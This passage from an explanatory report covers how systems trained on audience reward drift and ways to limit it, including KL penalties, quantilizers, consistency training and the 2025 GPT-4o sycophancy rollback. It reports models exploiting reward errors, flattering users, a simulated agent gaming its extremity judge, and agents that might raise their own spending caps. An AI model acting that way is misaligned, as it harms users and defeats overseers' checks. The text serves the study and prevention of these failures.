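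The usual KL penalty is also one-sided. It penalizes a model for writing things the reference model would rarely write, but barely penalizes it for abandoning things the reference model often wrote. If a model dropped half of its former answers and doubled the probability of the rest, its divergence from the reference would be only 0.69 nats. The divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the new model, would be infinite.

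*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this imbalance in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems. The researchers used the version with the best test scores as the reference and continued training with penalties of different strengths. Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed a fall in test scores, while a weight of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the reverse one. The researchers got better results by adding a correct answer from the reference model to every group of answers used in training. An operator with an audience reward could try the same with answers from the launch model that human raters approved, but the method relied on being able to check whether each answer was correct.

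Limiting divergence can also fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than before. For example, suppose the chance of an output's reward exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the share of outputs with rewards above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 1.5 to the average reward and 0.08 nats to the divergence. Raising the share above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand adds the same amount to the average reward but less than 0.002 nats to the divergence.

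The theorem shows that such models exist but leaves open whether training will find them. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. A model that used the best exploit they found in 1 percent of its answers would have moved more than 13 nats from the original model and gained almost no reward. Revenue and reposts are a greater worry than hearts, since one viral post can bring in thousands of times the usual amount, while a message either gets a heart or doesn't. Capping the reward prevents the problem but also removes differences above the cap, including real ones.

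Dropping the penalty is rarely a good way to address these weaknesses. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any such constraint often produces incoherent text.

### Stopping before quality falls

The standard picture of over-optimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. They treated a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. The true score rose at first and then fell as the divergence from the initial model grew. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

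*d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

for reinforcement learning, and *d*(*a* − *bd*) for choosing the best of *n* answers, where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The second curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the first curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues found that performance on new problems could fall even when the reward correctly checked every answer, because the model had learned shortcuts that worked only on its training problems.

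Operators can't take a safe divergence from these studies, because the relevant values differ widely. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves a model by only about 10 nats, while in Wolf and colleagues' first round, quality collapsed beyond about 200 nats. To find the peak, operators have to save the model at intervals, score each version on something that training doesn't use, such as expert ratings of its advice, and stop training when that score starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, because the true score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty.

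Early stopping limits the damage from a single run but gives up whatever reward further training would have earned. It fails if the next run continues from the stopped model, or if the outside score is too noisy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a test whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions inflates the winner's score by about 1.9 standard errors on average, so the operator should score the chosen version again on fresh examples. If engineers choose versions by the same test month after month, the test gradually becomes another reward.

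### Limiting extremity itself

A KL penalty limits movement in every direction, including improvements. A constraint can target extremity alone. The operator sets a limit, and training maximizes

reward − λ × (extremity − limit),

along with any KL penalty. The multiplier λ adjusts itself. After each check, the software adds a small multiple of (measured extremity − limit) to λ, without letting it fall below zero, so the penalty grows while the system is over the limit and shrinks when it is under.

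In the bell-curve example, suppose the limit lets the mean rise at most 0.1 above its launch value. The multiplier λ settles at 0.5, which cancels half the reward for extremity, and the mean moves by 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the operator then moves the reference, λ rises to 1, which cancels all the reward for extremity, and the mean stays where it is. The constraint still works when the reference moves because it limits the mean itself rather than the size of each move. The multiplier also measures how much the training objective would gain from a looser limit. At λ = 0.5, loosening the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.005.

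A limit on the average lets a system become blander in most conversations and more extreme in a few, so the operator should also limit the tail share and set separate limits for vulnerable groups. The multiplier reacts only after the system has crossed the limit, so a fast update can overshoot. The main weakness is the judge that measures extremity. Training now optimizes its score too, so the system can learn to get good scores without becoming less harmful, much as the simulated booking assistant learned to steer users away in ways its filter missed. Human raters whose scores never enter training can catch this.

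### Sampling from a trusted top fraction

An operator can have the launch model write 100 drafts, then publish one at random from the ten with the highest predicted reward. This is a *quantilizer*, a procedure that samples from the best fraction *q* of what a trusted model produces. No output can become more than 1/*q* times as probable as it was under the trusted model. If one draft in a thousand is dangerous, at most 1 percent of published posts will be, even if the reward model gives dangerous posts the highest scores. Always publishing the top draft could raise the figure to 9.5 percent.

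For rare harms, this guarantee is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. Sampling from the top tenth of outputs produces a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from the original model, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow the share of dangerous outputs to rise from 0.1 percent to about 43 percent.

Choosing from the top ten of 100 drafts instead of always taking the best one gives up some reward. If predicted reward follows a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best draft. Writing 100 drafts for each post also takes computing power. The guarantee disappears if the operator retrains the trusted model on the published posts, since each round can multiply the dangerous share by ten again. Choosing from a smaller top fraction doesn't always improve the results. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are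 heavy-tailed, raising the reward cutoff for selecting outputs eventually brings their true value back to the average.

### Bounding unwanted recommendations

For recommenders, *conformal risk control* can bound the expected share of unwanted items in a feed. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, applied it to Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose users can flag videos they don't want. The method removes items that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator takes *n* users whose data played no part in training and calculates *R*, the average share of their recommended videos that they flagged, for each possible threshold. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold for which

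*nR*/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable share. For a limit of 1 percent, 999 users would allow an observed share of about 0.9 percent, while 99 users would allow none at all.

The guarantee holds for a recommender of any quality, provided that raising the threshold never increases the unwanted share, the highest threshold meets the limit, and future users are *exchangeable* with those in the calibration data. Exchangeable roughly means that both groups come from the same population and behave in the same way.

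Removing videos can leave a feed too short, so De Toni and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged. This reduced ranking quality less than removal alone did. But the bound failed at first, because users flagged some videos only on the second viewing. It held again when the researchers limited replacements to videos that users had watched for some time on the first viewing. The bound also holds only on average across users. People who flagged many videos strongly influenced the threshold, which then removed more videos than necessary for everyone else.

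To limit drift, the operator would have to count items that a judge scores as extreme instead of items that viewers flag. Flags don't measure extremity, and someone who enjoys hostile videos will rarely flag them. The mathematics is the same for either count, but the judge's errors carry over into the bound.

A feedback loop makes the assumption of exchangeability less plausible, because the feed changes the people and data that the operator used to set the threshold. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, early readers' clicks determined the order that later readers saw, so a threshold based on the first fifty readers might not have suited the last fifty.

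Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose starting from a threshold that is certainly safe and lowering it in small steps, with fresh data after each one. A new threshold is acceptable only if

measured risk + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step

stays within the limit. The last term allows for people's reaction to the change. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, the measured risk at the new threshold is 3 percent and the sampling margin is 1 point. That leaves 1 point for the reaction, and if τ is 5 points per unit of threshold, the step can be at most 0.2. With high probability, every version along the way stays within the limit. The cost is a slow start with an overcautious feed. The method fails if people react more strongly than τ allows, and operators usually have to estimate τ from experience. Li and colleagues tested it on predictions of credit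 default, not on a feed.

No method can handle an arbitrarily strong feedback loop. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. *L* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. If *L* is 1 or more, the only way to guarantee that rate in every such environment once retraining has settled is to list every possible answer. If *L* is below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so a loop with *L* = 0.5 needs four times as much data as a system without feedback, and one with *L* = 0.9 needs a hundred times as much. For a feed, the equivalent would presumably be a guarantee that the operator could keep only by showing almost nothing.

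### Training for consistent answers

An operator can limit sycophancy by limiting how much a user's opinion changes the model's answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer and trained the model to give its original response. The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions not used in training.

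| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before → after | Accuracy on plain questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The improvement was 10 to 13 percentage points for the four Gemma models and 3 for Gemini, with little loss of accuracy. A similar method, which trained the model to match its internal activations instead of its answers, worked about equally well. Consistency training had larger side effects when the researchers used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Gemini's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent in one test, but the share of harmless requests it answered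 fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent in another.

Consistency training limits how much two answers can differ, but it doesn't ensure that either is good. If audience rewards have already made the plain answer extreme, the model will learn to give that extreme answer to everyone. Using the launch model's answers as targets would avoid this, but training on old answers can make the model less accurate. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4 percent. An operator could instead train on fresh answers after checking them against the stored launch answers.

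The method suits factual questions, where the user's opinion shouldn't matter, but it works less well for emotional conversations, because someone in crisis needs a different reply from someone who is merely curious.

### Agents that learn through memory

A KL penalty does not limit drift in an agent whose weights stay fixed while its memory changes. The simplest limit for such an agent is for the operator to regularly reset its memory to what it was at launch. This limits how long a bad lesson can last, but it also erases useful knowledge about customers and past mistakes. Resets fail if the agent relearns the lesson quickly. The simulated customer service agent started granting unreasonable refunds within ten rounds of a single high rating, so monthly resets would have been far too slow.

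The operator can instead limit how often the agent may reuse a past success. Suppose one in five uses of an unjustified but highly rated refund leads to another, which also earns a high rating and enters the memory. If the agent can use each entry ten times, every bad entry produces two more on average, and the habit spreads. With a limit of four uses, each produces an average of 0.8, and the habit dies out after an average of four further bad refunds. The limit also makes the agent forget good solutions sooner, and it fails if the agent turns its experience into a general rule, such as "refunds earn high ratings", because the limit applies only to past cases. Storing what happened without the rating would make such a rule harder to learn, but the agent would also lose evidence about what customers appreciated.

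Caps on spending and posting limit the damage an agent can do without changing what it learns. An agent that can refund no more than $200 a day can't lose more than $6,000 to refunds in a 30-day month. But it also has to turn away some justified requests on busy days. Software outside the agent's control should enforce the cap, since an agent that can edit its own settings might raise it.

A posting cap can make each post more extreme. If an agent that used to publish all ten of its daily drafts is limited to two, it may pick the two it expects to draw the most replies. If the audience rewards extremity, this has the same effect as an owner approving only the most extreme drafts. The operator can avoid this by having the software reject drafts that are too extreme and choose two of the rest at random.

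## Deciding when to release, hold or roll back

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who had tried it liked it, but some of the company's own testers thought it behaved oddly. OpenAI released the update, withdrew it within days, and published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds an update. Engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. That model learns from several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

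Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer and each of two new signals adds 0.6. The answer still loses 0.4 points with either new signal alone, but it gains 0.2 with both, so training starts to reinforce flattery. Testing changes one at a time can't detect this, so the combined model needs its own test.

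OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts on topics such as maths, coding and personality), safety checks, hands-on trials by staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users.

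OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

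### What the company's explanations leave open

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its longer explanation, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the things it examines in such tests but doesn't say how much weight it gave return visits in this decision. The employees' account suggests that return visits mattered a good deal.

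The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, in which case the decision-makers may have received a weaker warning than the testers intended.

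OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and employees told the Times that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports a comparison with a copy trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because the first post describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, while the second calls the April signal "additional".

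In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's second post, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. But a vague sense that a model is off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped a release every time a tester had one would release very little. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while someone counted how often the updated model praised bad ideas.

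### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and A/B results looked good. It also promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try updates early, and describe each update's known limitations. In its first post, it had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and let users choose among several personalities.

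OpenAI did include sycophancy tests in the GPT-5 system card it published in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside evaluations, one by Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media and one by an MIT lab, that also found GPT-5 better in conversations about mental health. The Stanford group found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

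Return visits continued to matter at OpenAI. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. Such a goal gives the people who choose between versions a reason to prefer whichever one brings users back, though it doesn't by itself make the next model sycophantic.

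### Setting the rules before the results arrive

An operator can avoid arguing about each release under pressure by writing down in advance which behaviours will block a release. The behaviours have to be specific enough for raters to count. "Personality" is too broad, but a rater can decide whether an answer praised a dangerous plan, accepted a false claim or encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Each behaviour needs its own limit on how much it can increase from the launch version, not from the last release.

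The new version should then go to a small share of users before a full release. This stage is useful only if someone measures the blocked behaviours. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small release, and it made the update look better. A small release also reaches few of the people most at risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random group of 10,000 users would include about seven. Before any real user sees the version, the operator should therefore test it on conversations typical of vulnerable users and have clinicians rate the answers. Volunteers can't replace this test, since people who sign up to try new chatbots may be unusually fond of them.

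Staging a release raises an ethical problem when the change protects users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of users, which included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. Still, once a protection has passed its test, the operator should give it to everyone, including the control group, even though this makes the comparison less reliable.

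Someone outside the product team should be able to stop a release. At OpenAI, the team that objected to HH could advise against releasing it but not block it. A veto works best if the person who holds it has no usage targets and has to give reasons, with examples, that others can check. If a chief executive can overrule the veto, the operator should record who did so and why. Some vetoes will block harmless updates, but this does less damage if a veto leads to another week of measurement than if it ends the project.

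The operator also needs a version to return to, and the previous one may not be good enough. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. An operator should keep a full copy of the most recent version that passed every limit, and practise restoring it. Changing the prompt is faster than a full rollback and can reduce harm in the meantime, as it did at OpenAI, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

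### Pausing a system that never stops learning

A continuously learning system may have no release meeting where anyone could object. OpenAI took about three days after starting its rollout to decide that the update had failed. A system on Cursor's five-hour cycle would have gone through fourteen more updates in that time.

A system that keeps learning from audience response needs a rule that pauses learning automatically. When an alarm sounds for a blocked behaviour, the software should pause every channel through which audience response can change the system, including new memories and prompt tests. It should do the same when the alarm can't be trusted, for instance because a vendor has replaced the LLM judge or the holdout has stopped working. Learning resumes once staff have found the cause and the system has passed its tests again.

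A pause leaves users with the drifted version, so if that version has already passed the limit, the operator has to roll back as well. By then, users will have rated thousands of the drifted version's answers. The operator should exclude those ratings from training, because the restored model may relearn the same behaviour from them. The operator also has to change the reward, or the restored model will probably drift the same way.

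### A worked decision

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot flattered users inappropriately in 4 percent of its answers at launch. Before the next round of training, its operator set a limit of 6 percent. A new version passes if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of inappropriate flattery lies below the limit, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the limit, the operator has people label more answers before deciding.

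The operator gives the new version to 1 percent of its ten million users for two weeks. Of these users, 41.2 percent return each day, compared with 40.0 percent for the current version. Raters find flattery in 148 of 2,000 answers, or 7.4 percent, with an interval of 6.3 to 8.5 percent, so the version fails.

People may have come back more often because the chatbot flattered them, though the product team may argue that they found it more useful. If flattery was the reason, the operator would be counting the harm as a benefit. To find out, the operator halves the weight on user reactions, retrains the chatbot and repeats the test.

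| | Current version | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return each day | 40.0% | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Flattering answers | 5.0% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| 95 percent interval | 4.0 to 6.0% | 6.3 to 8.5% | 3.9 to 5.7% |
| Decision | In use | Hold | Release to more users |

The second candidate keeps three quarters of the gain in return visits, so most of the gain did not depend on the extra flattery. The limit loses the remaining 0.3 percentage points, which across ten million users would be 30,000 fewer people returning each day. With 100,000 users in each test, a gap that small could also be chance.

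If the second candidate had lost the whole gain, the operator would have faced a harder choice and been tempted to raise the limit to 9 percent. The limit may well have been too strict, but staff should change it only for later candidates and give their reasons in writing. If they raise it whenever a popular version exceeds it, it won't restrain anything. If the first candidate had already reached all ten million users, the operator should have rolled it back on the same reading.

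### When users prefer the drifted version

OpenAI met little resistance when it withdrew HH, since its most vocal users had complained about the flattery from the start. It met much more when it replaced GPT-4o itself with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, according to a Verge report quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). Some complained about lost functions, and others felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again.

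In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. By then 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. The protesters objected partly to the newer model's colder personality. Fortune linked that coldness to guardrails meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o.

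HH had been the default for only a few days, while many people had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year. This suggests operators should roll back early, before users build habits around the drifted version. But the comparison is imperfect because HH's flattery was also cruder and easier to dislike.

Such protests don't prove that the old version was better, because that version may have created the preference for it. An operator can't dismiss them either, because users may miss a model that wrote better stories. To distinguish these cases, the operator can show unlabelled answers from both versions to new and long-standing users. If both groups prefer the old answers, the new version has probably lost something useful. If only the long-standing users do, they may have acquired the taste from the old version. New users may differ in other ways too, so a holdout group that never had the drifted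 version is a better comparison where one exists.

Return visits are an especially misleading measure for this decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more. Still, an operator who kept the old version because its heaviest users came back every day might be giving most weight to the people it served worst.

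OpenAI eventually let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". Offering a choice can preserve warmth without bringing back flattery, provided every personality has to stay within the same limits. If the operator keeps an old version for a while, it should leave reactions from that version's users out of training, tell them when the version will end, and avoid withdrawing it overnight from people who rely on it for emotional support.

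### What European law can reveal

All of these rules depend on the operator enforcing them against its own commercial interest. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some power over services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Providers must assess the systemic risks these services create, including risks from recommender systems, and take effective measures to reduce them. They must do this every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A recommender that retrains every night could drift a long way without a launch that triggers the pre-deployment assessment.

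A yearly assessment could reveal drift if it scored the same kinds of output in the same way each time. TikTok's 2025 report didn't do this, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). It gave one set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks" and concluded that the remaining risk was "Medium". It contained little about whether successive recommendations became more extreme. To evaluate a safeguard that spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules, it relied partly on the number of videos removed for breaking them. It also measured user tools by how many people adopted them, not by how they changed the feed. A feed could therefore get steadily worse without changing any figure in such a report.

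The DSA also requires these services to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data about the user's behaviour and traits. An auditor can compare that version with the personalized one every few months, much as Twitter could have done with its control group. Either comparison would miss changes in what creators post. The option also doesn't protect users who never switch to it.

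Access to data is more promising. Vetted researchers can request a large platform's internal data to study systemic risks. This data could include experiment results and monthly samples of the platform's recommendations, which would let researchers score old and new outputs on the same scale without relying on invented accounts. But they can only study what the platform kept, and requests take time. The DSA also requires independent audits each year, but these would reveal drift only if the auditor also scored outputs against a fixed baseline.

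### Enforcement against engagement-driven design

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before. TikTok can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its annual global revenue.

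Investigators used internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which suggests that a regulator can build a case from outputs and company records alone.

The finding is about how one person's feed changes as they keep watching, so it isn't evidence of drift over successive updates. The Commission could look for that drift by repeating its tests each year. Outsiders couldn't repeat them, because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for the tests.

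The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for rather than on signals such as viewing time. This would remove one audience reward, although users can also ask for extreme material.

Other cases concern features that keep people on a service. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, and Meta could be fined billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). Removing autoplay may reduce how much people watch, but it does not show whether the videos are becoming more extreme.

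Chatbots have only begun to come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and the law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties on risk assessment, audits and data access apply to ChatGPT's search function. The HH update did much of its damage in personal conversations, where people may not be searching for anything, so it is not yet clear how far the assessments will cover that kind of behaviour.

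Two further EU laws were still proposals in early December 2026. The KIDS Act, introduced in September, would cover AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Martin reports that it would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform might comply by adding a survey score with a small weight, which could leave the ranking unchanged, as with the two posts in the earlier example. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would add nearly twenty obligations on issues such as manipulative design. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

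### American laws on companion chatbots

Some American states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar safeguards against suicide and self-harm. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break for users known to be minors.

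From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because the chatbot has become more harmful, has more users or has got better at recognising distress. A fall could be worse than a rise if the chatbot has learned to keep people talking instead of referring them. As enacted, neither law requires an operator to measure flattery or compare its chatbot with an earlier version.

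California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. A court can order a company to hand over its test results and internal messages, which may show what staff knew when they chose between two versions. These records could reveal drift in more detail than any of the required reports, but only after someone has been hurt.
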